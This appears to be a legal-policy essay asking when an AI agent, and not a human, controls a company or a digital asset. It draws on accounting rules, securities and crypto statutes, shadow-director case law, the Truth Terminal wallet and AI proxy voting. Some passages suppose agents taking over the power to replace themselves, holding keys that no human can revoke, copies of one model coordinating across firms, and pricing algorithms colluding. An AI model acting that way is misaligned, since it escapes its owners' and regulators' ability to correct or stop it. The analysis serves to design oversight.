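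At Marram, the test would make the agent's acts the company's acts in all three versions, as long as the company could stop the agent and kept the revenue. That helps an injured customer, but it does not show who controls the company. For that, a legislature would have to apply the test again to the people behind the company. The shareholder in versions A and B would meet both conditions. In version C, the man has control and his sister has the benefit, so two relatives could avoid the test by splitting control and benefit between them. A statute that requires both should therefore let officials combine the control and benefit held by people who act for each other, as accountants do under IFRS 10.

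### Which AI is the controller?

If no human qualifies as the controller, the law still has to identify which AI does. Marram's owner might replace the underlying model every few months, and the agent might create a sub-agent for each order and delete it an hour later. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheaper agents to test the router. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Those agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the change.

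Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI systems. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human who is answerable for it, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the right one. They think the law will need both, because owners often cannot foresee or supervise what their AI agents do.

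They illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame for everything and Betty does not care about her, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's offences or hand over her assets before a court can seize them. The law should treat the twins as two actors in the first situation and as one in the second. For AI systems, the number of copies matters less than whether they pursue the same goal.

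Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. An act would need a secure digital certificate to count legally as the A-corp's. The human owner would first give the certificate to a managing AI, which could then pass limited permissions to other agents, for example to buy stock but not to borrow.

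The certificate would provide thin identity, because it leads to a named owner. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, so a managing AI would have good reason to share access to these only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. This prediction about competition is plausible in the long run, but human companies with quarrelling managers can survive for decades.

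For a law on wealth, the certificate is the more useful part. If Marram registered the credentials that authorise payments, the entry would stay accurate as models and sub-agents changed, whereas an entry naming a model would be out of date after the next upgrade. Inspectors could also ask who replaces the models. An owner who swaps models is using her power to remove the agent, but an agent that chooses its own successor may have taken over that power. However, an A-corp's owner could be as passive as the woman in version C, so the certificate would show whom to hold responsible but not whether she decides anything.

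### One model and a thousand firms

Suppose a thousand competing retailers take advice from the same model. Each makes £100,000 a year in profit and pays the laboratory £2,000. The laboratory collects £2 million, but its fee is 2 per cent of any one firm's profit, and each retailer can cancel at any time. Under IFRS 10 the laboratory is a supplier and controls none of them. Under Diamantis's test it has substantial control over the algorithm, but the retailers take most of the benefit, much as users of a search engine do.

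But looking at the firms one at a time can hide a great deal of influence. The laboratory could change the advice to all thousand retailers with a single update. If it made the model favour a wholesaler it secretly owned, it would be directing their purchases for its own profit. Each retailer could still cancel, but would not know it had a reason to, and IFRS 10 counts missing information as a barrier to using a right. The case for treating the laboratory as a controller would then be much stronger, at least for the purchases.

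The model might also coordinate the retailers without anyone at the laboratory intending it. Diamantis notes that pricing algorithms at competing retailers can collude to raise prices. On Arbel and colleagues' account, whether the thousand copies amount to one controller depends on their goals. Copies that each try to make their own retailer richer are rivals, even though they share a design. If they all pursue a common goal, a single actor is influencing a thousand firms, none of which looks unusual by itself.

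Similar behaviour would not prove a common goal, since a thousand shops may all discount umbrellas in a dry summer because they have read the same forecast. A regulator could learn more from an experiment in which one copy could help another copy's retailer at its own retailer's expense. If the copy did so repeatedly, without instructions from either firm, that would be evidence that the copies were working together. The regulator would probably need the laboratory's cooperation to run the experiment, because no single retailer has access to the other copies.

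## Who controls an asset when software can transfer it

An asset has no board, shareholders' meeting or managers, so control of it means the power to dispose of it, whether by selling it, spending it or giving it away. Three laws define this power precisely enough for a legislature to copy, although they were written for other purposes. One covers the disclosure of large shareholdings in the United States, another covers loans and sales of digital assets in American commercial law, and the third covers the ownership of cryptoassets in Scotland.

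### The power to vote or to sell

American securities law requires anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it. eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner*, the online text of Rule 13d-3, defines a beneficial owner for this purpose as any person who has or shares voting or investment power over a share. Voting power is the power to vote the share or direct how someone else votes it, and investment power is the power to dispose of it or direct its disposal. Either power can come from a contract, an informal understanding or any other relationship.

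Two people can therefore be beneficial owners of the same share. Suppose an advisory firm manages 50,000 accounts, each with 100 shares in a company that has issued 80 million. The firm can sell all 5 million of these shares, so it is the beneficial owner of 6.25 per cent of the company and has to disclose its position. Each client owns far less than 1 per cent and does not have to disclose it.

The clients still count as beneficial owners even if they have handed over every decision. The rule includes anyone who has the right to acquire either power within sixty days. One of its examples is the right to revoke a discretionary account, in which the adviser trades without asking the client each time. A lender that holds shares as security generally does not count as a beneficial owner until it has taken the steps needed to declare a default and has decided to use its power over the shares.

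### Benefit, exclusion and transfer

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that American states enact, sometimes with changes. Its section 12-105 defines control of a "controllable electronic record", a category that can include bitcoin but leaves out bank deposits and ordinary shareholdings. The definition matters mainly to buyers and lenders, who need to know whether anyone else has a better claim to the asset. Under New York's version, which appears in New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record*, the record or the system that holds it must give a person:

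- the power to take substantially all the benefit of the record;
- the exclusive power to prevent others from taking that benefit;
- the exclusive power to transfer control to someone else;
- a ready way to identify herself as the holder of these powers, for which a cryptographic key or an account number will do.

"Exclusive" has a looser meaning here than in ordinary speech. A person's power is still exclusive even if she shares it, or if the system contains a program that can transfer the asset without her. The law also presumes that a person who has the powers to exclude and to transfer has them exclusively, so anyone who disputes her control must prove otherwise.

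However, a person who needs someone else's signature to move an asset does not always have control of it. Suppose Ann can move some coins only if Ben also signs. If Ben needs Ann's signature too, they share the power and it counts as exclusive. If Ben can move the coins alone, Ann's power is not exclusive, so she does not have control.

The rule works less well if Ben is an AI agent. The provision that denies Ann control applies only where the other signatory is a "person", which the agent is not. The agent is also not clearly part of the system that records the coins, unless someone has written it into the blockchain itself. A court could still find that Ann lacks control, because she cannot exclude anybody or transfer anything by herself, but it would have to rely on the section's general requirements, since the detailed rules on sharing cover only other people and built-in programs.

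### A presumption of ownership

The Scottish Parliament's *Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent in April, has a much simpler test. A person controls a digital asset if she can initiate a transfer of it, and the law then presumes that she owns it unless someone shows otherwise. The Act covers assets that exist independently of the legal system and come from an electronic system with an immutable record of transactions, which prevents anyone from spending the same asset twice. It therefore covers bitcoin but not a bank balance, which is a legal claim against the bank.

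The Bill originally presumed that a person with control had exclusive control, and then that a person with exclusive control was the owner. Bremner's briefing for members of the Parliament, *Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill*, reports that several stakeholders objected that people often share control of digital assets, including with people who do not own them. The Scottish Government decided to remove exclusivity, and the final Act does not mention it. If two people can each initiate a transfer, the Act apparently presumes that both are owners until one of them produces evidence.

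### Four holdings

A robo-adviser is an online service that asks clients about their goals and risk tolerance, then uses software to choose and trade their investments. Clients usually sign a discretionary mandate, which lets the firm trade within agreed limits without asking them. The table applies the three tests to a robo-adviser account and three other holdings. Rule 13d-3 covers only certain shares, and the other two tests cover only digital assets, so several of the answers show what would happen if a legislature used the same wording in a broader law.

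| Holding | Rule 13d-3: who can vote or dispose of it? | UCC 12-105: who can take the benefit, exclude others and transfer it? | Scottish Act: who can initiate a transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser account | The firm, and the client if she can revoke the mandate within 60 days | The client | The firm and the client |
| Fund that an algorithm trades | The management firm | The fund, acting through its manager | The management firm |
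| Company bank account with a spending limit for an agent | The company and its director | The company | The company, its director and anyone else who can make payments |
| Crypto wallet whose key only the software can use | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

In the robo-adviser account, the software may choose every trade, but the client can close the account and the firm can change the software. The firm earns only a fee, so it does not take substantially all the benefit. Rule 13d-3 nevertheless counts the firm, because a regulator that monitors takeovers wants to know who can sell or vote a large block of shares, whoever profits from it. (Whether an adviser controls a company when clients merely follow its voting recommendations is a question for company law.)

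The fund's investors have less power than the robo-adviser's clients. The investors can usually take their money out, but they cannot tell the manager to sell a particular share, so they would not normally count as beneficial owners under Rule 13d-3. The manager counts as one even if no employee has chosen a trade for years, because it can switch off or override the algorithm.

Suppose Marram's bank account holds £200,000 and its agent may pay out up to £5,000 a day. The limit restricts only how fast the agent can spend, so the agent could empty the account in 40 days if nobody checked, even though the limit makes it look like a junior employee with a company card. Applied to bank accounts, the Scottish test would treat the agent's £5,000 and the director's power over the whole balance the same, because it depends on the ability to initiate a transfer, not the amount. It would also make every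 employee with a company card a presumed owner, so the presumption would have to be easy to rebut.

A cryptocurrency wallet's private key, which the Law Society of Scotland's journal compares to a highly secure password, lets its holder transfer whatever is at the matching address. If only the software can use the key, no human can spend the coins or stop the software from spending them.

### Where the word "person" stops the tests

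Under all three tests, nobody controls the wallet, because each test requires a person to hold the power. American securities law defines a person as a human, a company or a government body. The Uniform Commercial Code's definition is broader and ends with "any other legal or commercial entity", but software by itself is neither a legal nor a commercial entity. The Scottish Parliament's explanatory notes refer readers to a general Act on interpretation, under which "person" includes groups of people, incorporated or not. The Scottish test requires that a person be able to initiate a transfer. An AI agent could do this more easily than most humans, but it is not a person under that definition.

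The word "person" also affects what happens when coins enter or leave a wallet that only software can use. Under the Scottish Act, a transfer takes place when one person loses the ability to transfer an asset and another person gains it, directly or indirectly. If an owner sends her coins to such a wallet, it is hard to identify another person who gains that ability. Her transaction better fits the Act's definition of a "divestiture transaction", because afterwards no person can do anything with the coins. On that reading, she has given up the coins without transferring them to anyone, even if the software later spends them.

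She might still own the coins, because losing control does not by itself end ownership. If she meant to abandon them, the Crown could own them, even though no official can move them. Scots common law generally gives abandoned goods to the Crown, and the Act applies the common-law rules for acquiring physical goods to digital assets. The Act also protects someone who buys in good faith from a person who was not the owner, so a shop that accepted the coins might have to argue that the software's payment was really a person's act.

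Rule 13d-3 offers a partial remedy by treating a person as the beneficial owner if she uses any "contract, arrangement, or device" to divest herself of beneficial ownership as part of a scheme to evade the reporting requirements. Companies can issue shares as digital tokens, so someone might put a 6 per cent stake in a wallet that only software could use to avoid disclosing it. The rule would still count the shares as hers, and no one would have to decide whether the software controls them. It would probably not apply to an artist who gave up the key as an experiment, because there would be no scheme to evade reporting.

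### Truth Terminal

The best-known fortune attributed to an AI came from an artist's experiment. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher, created the chatbot Truth Terminal in 2024 and let it post on X. The investor Marc Andreessen agreed to give it a grant and sent about 0.87 bitcoin "to the bot—or to Ayrey", according to the Daily Dot, which could not tell whether the bot interacted with the wallet at all. Whoever controlled the wallet moved most of the money through a series of other wallets.

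The bot later received much larger sums. Traders created a token called GOAT in response to its posts, and the tokens allocated to the bot rose in value to more than a million dollars, according to Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Admirers donated other tokens. CryptoRank later gave the portfolio of more than 500 tokens a paper value of $43 million, but selling many of them would have made their prices collapse.

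In a post reported by ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity designed to meet the bot's needs. He promised to leave the wallet's holdings alone until a transparent governance process was in place, but in practice he could still break that promise. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) reports that Ayrey asked the bot what it wanted and then worked to carry out its wishes. He could therefore override the bot by not acting on them.

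The legal entity was to be a foundation. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that it would manage the bot's intellectual property and wallet and protect the project from outside interference, as a short-term arrangement until the bot could become an autonomous entity. In October 2025, *An AI became a crypto millionaire* still described Ayrey as building a non-profit foundation, so it is unclear how complete the arrangement was when first reported. The bot's holdings of another token, Fartcoin, were sold privately on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* attributes that condition to Ayrey.

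Before any transfer to the foundation, Ayrey would have met all three tests. He could move the tokens, keep others out and spend the money on himself. Scots law would have presumed that he owned them. A donor could have tried to rebut that by showing that the gift was meant for the bot, but the bot cannot own anything, so a court would have had to treat the gift as Ayrey's or as never validly made. Once a foundation holds the wallet, the foundation meets the tests, because it is a legal person. The result would be the same whether its managers ignored the bot or did everything it asked.

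### Agents that hold their own keys

Truth Terminal's wallet had a human manager, but an agent could hold a key that no human can use. Shawn Bayern, a law professor whom Fagan cites, argued in 2014 that banks and the legal system could let accounts transact with each other on proof of a passcode alone, with no functional need for a person's name on the account. Blockchains already work this way. The legal difficulties arise later, when somebody wants to tax the money, recover it or sue over it.

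A valid signature proves little more than that somebody or something used the key. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the technical standards that companies use to identify agents. These can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap", and it means that no clearly identifiable person owns the agent's earnings or is responsible for the harm it causes.

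Court orders are also much less effective when only an AI system holds the key. A judge can order a person to hand over coins and punish her if she refuses, but the order won't recover them if she truly cannot comply. Creditors would then have to pursue whatever else she owns. Outsiders can rarely check a person's claim to have no key, because she can copy one without leaving any trace on the blockchain. If a tax authority accepted "the AI controls it" as an answer, many people would soon give it. It would be safer to presume that whoever set up or funded the wallet can still use it, unless that person proves otherwise.

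Even if she proves it, she may be liable for having given up the key. Blycha and colleagues argue that a deployer cannot escape liability because an agent's behaviour was unpredictable, since liability depends on whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it came about. In their view, a responsible director could not authorise an agent that might exceed its instructions unless its authority was limited and someone could revoke it. On this argument, somebody can be held responsible for the human decision to give an agent the only key, whatever the agent later does with the money.

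They propose registering each agent to one or more identified legal persons, with machine-readable legal terms that software checks whenever the agent acts and a way to end its authority. They acknowledge that participants outside the scheme limit it. An agent with its own money has little reason to register unless the businesses it wants to buy from refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

Under Fagan's rule, untraceable software goes to whoever first takes custody of it. The rule would apply mainly to software in the cloud, where taking custody means gaining decrypted access. Software on a physical server with a single user would go to that user. For a wallet, the first party to gain access would also get the key and the coins. This would quickly return the money to human control, but it would also reward people for breaking into wallets, and it is hard for outsiders to tell an ownerless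 wallet from one whose owner has not touched it for a year.

Courts will need technical help with such disputes. In England, a panel of lawyers and technologists published a guide to the control of digital assets in March 2026. DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) describes the guide as a practical reference for judges, not a legal opinion.

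### Exclusivity, discretion and revocability

A legislature that wanted to treat some software as the controller of an asset would have to replace "person" in these tests and then decide which kind of power counts. Exclusivity is a poor choice because it doesn't show whether a human can revoke the power. Suppose a wallet lets an agent and a human contractor each withdraw £1,000 a day, and nobody can change these permissions. The agent's power is not exclusive, but no human can take it away. A robo-adviser's mandate might give the firm exclusive power to trade by barring the client from trading while it lasts, yet the client can end the mandate at any time.

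Discretion, the freedom to choose what to do with the asset, is not enough to establish AI control either. A robo-adviser has plenty of discretion but is still a tool, so a rule based on discretion alone would count a great deal of ordinary investment as AI-controlled.

The test that comes closest to separating a tool from a controller is whether a person can revoke the software's power before the asset is gone. This resembles the right to remove a manager under IFRS 10. It explains why the robo-adviser account, the fund and the bank account all have human controllers and the wallet does not. It also fits Truth Terminal, whose requests had no effect unless Ayrey carried them out.

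The right to revoke has to work quickly enough to matter. The sixty-day period in Rule 13d-3 may suit the disclosure of shareholdings, but it is too long here because Marram's agent could empty the account in forty days. If the director checks the balance once a week and the bank needs another day to cut off access, the agent could spend at most eight days' allowance, which is £40,000 or a fifth of the account. Without a daily limit, it could spend everything in an afternoon, and her right to revoke would give little protection.

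Discretion matters once nobody can revoke the software's power. A program that releases coins to a named child on her eighteenth birthday may be impossible to stop, but it makes no choices. Like the gold-trading program in Knobel's example, it is closer to a locked box than to a controller. An agent that nobody can stop and that chooses whom to pay controls the asset in any practical sense.

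## Control of a company through votes, appointments and instructions

Shareholders can control a company through their votes and the directors they appoint, and an outsider can control it if the directors follow the outsider's wishes. Company law has tests for each kind of control. The tests for votes and appointments depend on rights, which an AI agent cannot hold. The tests for instructions depend on how directors reach their decisions, and an agent could meet several of them if the law did not require the controller to be a person.

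### The British register

British companies generally have to find out who has significant control over them and report it to Companies House, the company registry. The UK Government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) lists five conditions, any one of which makes a person a controller. The first three are holding more than 25 per cent of the shares, holding more than 25 per cent of the votes, and having the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board. The fourth is exercising "significant influence or control" over the company, or having the right to. The fifth is having such influence or control over a trust or partnership that itself meets one of the conditions.

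An agent fails the first three because it cannot hold shares or rights. Marram's shareholder could promise to appoint whichever directors the agent names, but the agent could not enforce her promise.

The fourth condition is much closer to what an agent does. Under the guidance, someone who can direct a company's activities has control, and someone who can ensure that the company generally adopts the activities they want has significant influence. Neither requires financial gain. Under IFRS 10, by contrast, the man in version C of Marram might avoid being counted as controlling the company by letting the profits go to a sister who acts independently. On the British register he would still count if he directed the company.

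Three of the guidance's examples of actual influence would fit an AI agent well:

- someone outside the board who regularly directs or influences a significant section of it;
- someone whom the board regularly consults and whose views influence its decisions;
- a founder with few shares left, whose advice on how to vote the majority shareholders always or almost always follow.

None of the three requires a contract or a vote. If the founder retired and the shareholders started following an agent's advice instead, the agent would meet the condition except that it is not a legal person.

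The guidance also lists roles that do not by themselves amount to significant influence, including lawyers, accountants, management consultants, investment managers, suppliers, customers, lenders and the company's own directors. This exception does not apply if the role differs materially from its usual form, or if it is only one of several ways the person can influence the company. The guidance gives the example of a director who also owns intellectual property the business needs and uses it to influence decisions.

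The laboratory that built Marram's model would normally be exempt as a supplier. The agent is harder to classify. An agent that only answers tax questions resembles a tax adviser, but one that also chooses the stock, writes the budget and has access to the bank account would have several ways of influencing the company. It would probably lose the exemption even if the guidance covered software.

### Power "whether or not exercised"

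The United States uses a broader definition when it reviews foreign investments in American businesses. Under eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, control is the power to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a business, "whether or not exercised". The power may come from shares, board seats, proxy voting, contracts, informal arrangements or "other means". Important matters include selling the principal assets, paying dividends, approving the budget, entering new lines of business, signing or ending significant contracts, and appointing senior managers.

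The regulation's own examples show how little the size of a stake can matter:

| Investor's stake | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | To terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | To veto important matters, such as dismissing senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | To appoint one of seven directors, plus standard protections for minority shareholders | No |
| 20% | To block certain dealings with the majority investors, after irrevocably agreeing to be passive | No |
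| 2%, as general partner | To decide all important matters alone | Yes |
| 49% each, as two limited partners | None | No |

The definition of control does not specify who or what must hold the power, although the surrounding rules concern foreign persons. A legislature could therefore adapt it to cover software with fewer changes than the tests for digital assets would need. An agent's passwords would easily count as "other means". If Marram's agent can cancel supply contracts, it has much the same power as the investor with 7 per cent, though the shareholder can presumably remove the agent's power more easily.

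Because unused power counts, the agent would qualify on the day it received the passwords, before it had done anything. The shareholder would also qualify through her votes, as she does under IFRS 10, no matter how long she had neglected the company. Under the regulation, several parties can control one business. In its last example, the limited partners and the general partner each have control once the limited partners gain a veto over major investments and the right to choose the fund's representatives on other companies' boards.

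Such a definition could be useful for a register, which would list everyone and everything with power over a company. It would not work for a ban because it would count the AI in version A as a controller, alongside the human who sets the strategy and reads the reports.

The case of the investor with 20 per cent suggests that owners could keep an agent outside the definition by setting permissions that prevent it from deciding any of the listed matters. However, that investor's agreement is irrevocable and rules out control completely, which makes it a much stronger guarantee than a spending limit that Marram's owner can lift from her phone.

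### Shadow directors

Someone with no shares and no seat on the board may still run a company by telling its directors what to do. Under the part of the British Companies Act 2006 titled *A company's directors*, this person is a shadow director if the directors are "accustomed to act" on the person's directions or instructions. In a paper on shadow directors' duties, Witney notes that the definition comes from an Act of 1917. Giving professional advice that the directors act on does not by itself make someone a shadow director.

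The leading English case is *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another* (2000), usually spelled *Deverell*, which arose under the law that disqualifies people from running companies. According to Vistra's *The Deverell case*, the trial judge had looked for a board that had cast itself in a "subservient role". The Court of Appeal held that such subservience was sufficient proof but not necessary. Lord Justice Morritt said Parliament wanted to identify people with "real influence" over at least some of a company's affairs. He saw no sharp line between advice and instruction, since both are forms of guidance.

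Two other parts of his reasoning would suit software. First, a court does not have to find that the shadow director meant to give an order or that the board thought it was receiving one. Proof of what the person communicated and what the directors then did will usually be enough. Second, the directors may have considered each instruction before following it. An inspector at Marram could therefore compare the agent's messages with the payments that followed, without asking whether an agent can intend anything.

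### What "accustomed" requires

A director can occasionally refuse someone's directions and still be accustomed to following them. *Instant Access Properties Ltd v Rosser & others* (Morgan, 2018), a High Court judgment, concerned a company whose director, Mrs Gifford, was an accountant with no real business experience. She held the post because it did not suit two men, Mr Moore and Mr Rosser, to hold it themselves. They expected her to follow their directions. Although she sometimes did not, the judge found that she was accustomed to following them, and that both men were shadow directors for at least some of the company's activities. He noted that giving the board a report is different from giving it an instruction, so an agent that only sends its owner monthly figures would not qualify as a shadow director.

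Morgan took two more rules from an earlier case, *Ultraframe*. A governing majority of the board following the outsider is enough, so one idle or independent director makes no difference. The outsider becomes a shadow director only once the board is in the habit of following them, so earlier transactions are unaffected. Neither case sets the number of months needed to establish that habit. A court can decide this in hindsight, but a tax on AI-controlled companies would need a fixed period so that owners could tell when it began to apply.

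Pressure alone does not establish control of a company. Under *Ultraframe*, a lender protecting its own money can impose conditions on a company without controlling it, even if the directors feel they have little practical choice but to accept.

An Australian court applied similar reasoning to Apple. A company called Buzzle needed Apple's consent to a critical transaction, and its directors felt that they had "absolutely no choice but to agree" to Apple's conditions. Buzzle later went into liquidation and argued that Apple had been its shadow director, but the New South Wales Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 2011. Bright Law's *Buzzle shadow director appeal dismissed* lists the court's propositions, including that a board may generally heed someone's advice without making that person a shadow director. The person must have the potential to control the board, and there must be evidence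 that they used it, whereas unused power would have been enough under the American investment rule.

The court also required a causal link between the outsider's wishes and the directors' actions. Mondaq's *Not buzzing at shadows* (2011) explains that this link exists only if the directors treat those wishes as a sufficient reason to act. If they weigh the wishes as one factor and conclude that complying is best for the company, they have made the decision themselves.

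*Deverell* and *Buzzle* could lead to different results in version B, where the shareholder approves each proposal within seconds. An English court could point to the thousands of proposals she has approved. An Australian court would ask why she approved them. She might answer that the agent is nearly always right, so following it is in Marram's interest. That is a judgement about the company, but she made it once, about the agent in general, and may not have thought about any particular purchase since. *Buzzle* does not settle whether one general decision to trust an adviser counts as deciding everything the adviser later proposes. The better answer is probably that it does for as long as she keeps checking whether the agent still deserves her trust.

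### An AI cannot be a shadow director

Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, said in a May 2026 lecture that an AI system cannot be a shadow director, because the definition requires a person and Australian law has not given AI legal personality (Bell 2026, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*). A company can be a shadow director because legislation makes it a person. An AI cannot be an ordinary director either, because Australian companies may appoint only individuals aged 18 or over.

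Several organisations have announced AI "directors" anyway, though none of Bell's main examples had a vote. A Hong Kong investment firm gave an algorithm called Vital observer status on its board in 2014, and the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales appointed an AI adviser named Alice Ing in 2024. Software that prepares the directors' papers may have more influence, though it attracts less publicity. Lloyds Banking Group announced in April 2026 that it had put an AI tool in its boardroom, mainly to help executives prepare for meetings.

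Bell then asks whether the policy behind the rule might reach beyond its wording to include an AI with real influence over a company, if the law exists to find those who have such influence. He does not answer because, as a sitting judge, he may have to decide the point in court. He does raise the practical difficulty of who would answer for the AI's breaches, which could be its provider, the company that uses it, or both.

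His question is a good one for a law that holds people to a director's duties, because an AI cannot pay compensation and disqualifying it would achieve little. It is easier to answer for a register, since Marram could report that its director habitually follows an agent without anyone having to decide whether the agent owes Marram any duties.

But simply replacing "person" with "person or AI system" could make the law too broad. Bell cites a 2025 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 35 per cent of American directors said their boards had brought AI into their oversight work. The British guidance includes anyone whom a board regularly consults and whose views influence its decisions. If "anyone" included software, many of the boards in the survey would have to report a chatbot. The narrower test of whether a board is accustomed to following instructions would exclude most of them.

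### Delegation by directors

Company law also limits what directors may delegate. Section 198D of Australia's Corporations Act lets them delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". Bell concludes that directors have no power to delegate to an AI. Simpson Grierson, a New Zealand law firm, reads New Zealand's companies legislation the same way.

Directors can, however, delegate to an employee who uses AI. They remain responsible for what the employee does unless they reasonably believed that the employee would respect directors' duties and was reliable and competent. Bell asks whether the employee must be competent at the task or at using AI for it. He also asks whether a delegation is really to the AI if the employee only passes on its output. Suppose Marram's shareholder hired a clerk to enter whatever the agent recommended. On paper she would have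 delegated to a person, as the Act requires, but the clerk would make none of the decisions.

Another provision protects directors who rely on information from employees or experts, if they assess it independently. Bell doubts that directors can assess an AI's output independently when nobody can reconstruct its reasoning. He thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation could use the business judgment rule, which protects directors who make an honest, informed and rational decision that later turns out badly. Montagnani and Passador (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*. Courts defer to directors on the assumption that directors make their own decisions, and the paper argues that this deference is defensible only where AI informs human judgement rather than replacing it.

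These rules settle who is to blame by keeping the directors responsible, but they do not stop an agent from running a company. If the shareholder lets the agent choose every supplier, she loses some of her legal defences, but the goods still arrive and the bank still pays. A legislature therefore cannot treat the ban on delegation as proof that humans control companies. The rules are more useful as a source of evidence. Bell suggests that boards should require managers to disclose when they have used AI in a report or recommendation, how they used it and what they checked, and an inspector could ask for those disclosures.

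### Investors who follow an adviser

Habitual compliance happens on a large scale in stock markets. Investment managers vote on thousands of resolutions a year for their clients, and many pay a proxy adviser to analyse the resolutions and recommend how to vote. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis dominate the business. When a manager follows an adviser's recommendations automatically, critics call it "robovoting".

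Manhattan Institute's *Proxy Advisors and Market Power* counted 114 institutional investors that voted in lockstep with one of the two advisers in 2020, 86 per cent of them with ISS. The 114 together managed more than $5 trillion. An earlier count by ACCF, a business-backed policy group, found 175 investors that historically voted with ISS, also managing more than $5 trillion. Both organisations have criticised the advisers' power, but there is little doubt that the pattern exists.

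If a board followed an outsider this faithfully, a court might well call the outsider a shadow director. But even unconnected shareholders normally vote the same way on most resolutions, because most are uncontroversial. A Morningstar analysis in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026) found that average support for management's resolutions was 95.6 per cent in 2025. Two investors who each backed management that often, but voted independently, would agree on about 91.6 per cent of resolutions (0.956² + 0.044²).

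The figures for director elections are even more lopsided. ISS opposed 3 per cent of the candidates in uncontested American elections in 2026, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Staying Alive*. An investor who voted for every candidate without doing any research would have agreed with ISS 97 per cent of the time.

A manager can agree with ISS 99 per cent of the time and still often reject its objections. Suppose ISS makes 1,000 recommendations and opposes 30 candidates. A manager who supports ten of those 30 and otherwise votes with ISS agrees with it 99 per cent of the time, but has rejected a third of its objections. Almost everyone supports the other 970 candidates, so only the votes on the 30 show much about the manager's independence.

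The results of those contested recommendations suggest that ISS has real but limited influence. Candidates it opposed in 2026 received 12.6 percentage points less support than those it backed. If investors with most of the votes had followed its recommendations, the gap would have been more than 50 points. Some of the gap may come from shareholders who opposed the same candidates for their own reasons.

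Alliance Advisors studied how 15 of the largest international investors voted at Britain's biggest listed companies in 2025. Those that used only ISS as an adviser also voted closely in line with Glass Lewis, another adviser. Alliance Advisors takes this as a sign that advisers may reflect a consensus more than they create it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the two advisers usually recommend the same thing, an investor that copied ISS without thinking would match Glass Lewis too.

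### Investors who use AI to vote

Some asset managers are now replacing outside proxy advisers with software. JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, stopped using ISS and Glass Lewis in January 2026 and turned to an in-house AI platform called Proxy IQ (Torrenzano, 2026, *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*). ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* reports that the platform will cover all aspects of voting at American companies. According to Private Banker International, Proxy IQ analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produces recommendations for portfolio managers, so humans still formally decide how to vote.

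Torrenzano, who runs a communications firm, argues that JPMorgan may be making itself the new gatekeeper. That would move power to JPMorgan, not to its software. The bank could not rewrite ISS's analysis, but it can change Proxy IQ or switch it off. How often portfolio managers agree with the platform doesn't show whether anyone at the bank does this when it is wrong, and the rate of agreement with ISS had the same limitation.

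Agreement between a manager's votes and an outside adviser's recommendations is also becoming harder to interpret. Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* describes a shift from standard recommendations to voting frameworks that each client customises. If a manager writes the policy and the adviser only applies it, perfect agreement may show that the adviser is following the manager's instructions.

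An AI that decided all of one manager's votes would not control the companies in the portfolio if the manager held only 5 per cent of each. Ten such managers using one model would together hold 50 per cent. Under the American investment rule, control would then depend on whether they had an arrangement to act together. In one of the rule's examples, five foreign investors who together own half of a company control it because they have informally agreed to vote as a block, but they would not control it without such an arrangement. Ten managers who bought the same software separately look more like investors without an arrangement, even if the software always produces ten identical votes. A legislature worried about AI influence over companies would have to add a rule for shared models, because existing law requires an understanding between people.

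### What if the advice had been bad?

A person's agreement with an AI agent is evidence that the agent controls them only if they would also have accepted bad advice. As long as the agent performs well, a director who checks its proposals and approves the good ones will have almost the same record as one who approves everything unread.

Suppose Marram's agent makes 10,000 proposals in a month, of which 100 would harm the company. Three directors might respond as follows:

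| Director | Approves | Harmful proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every proposal and makes no mistakes | 99% | 100 |
| Refuses one in every hundred at random, to look diligent | 99% | about 1 |
| Signs everything | 100% | 0 |

The first two have the same approval rate, but only the first has real control over what Marram does. The second and third are practically the same, although a law that required a minimum number of refusals would treat them differently.

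An inspector could find out which director Marram has by inserting a few harmful proposals and cancelling them before they took effect. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in its coding agent used much the same method. The planted proposals would have to resemble real mistakes, because a director who rejects an obviously fraudulent payment might still miss an order for ten times too much stock.

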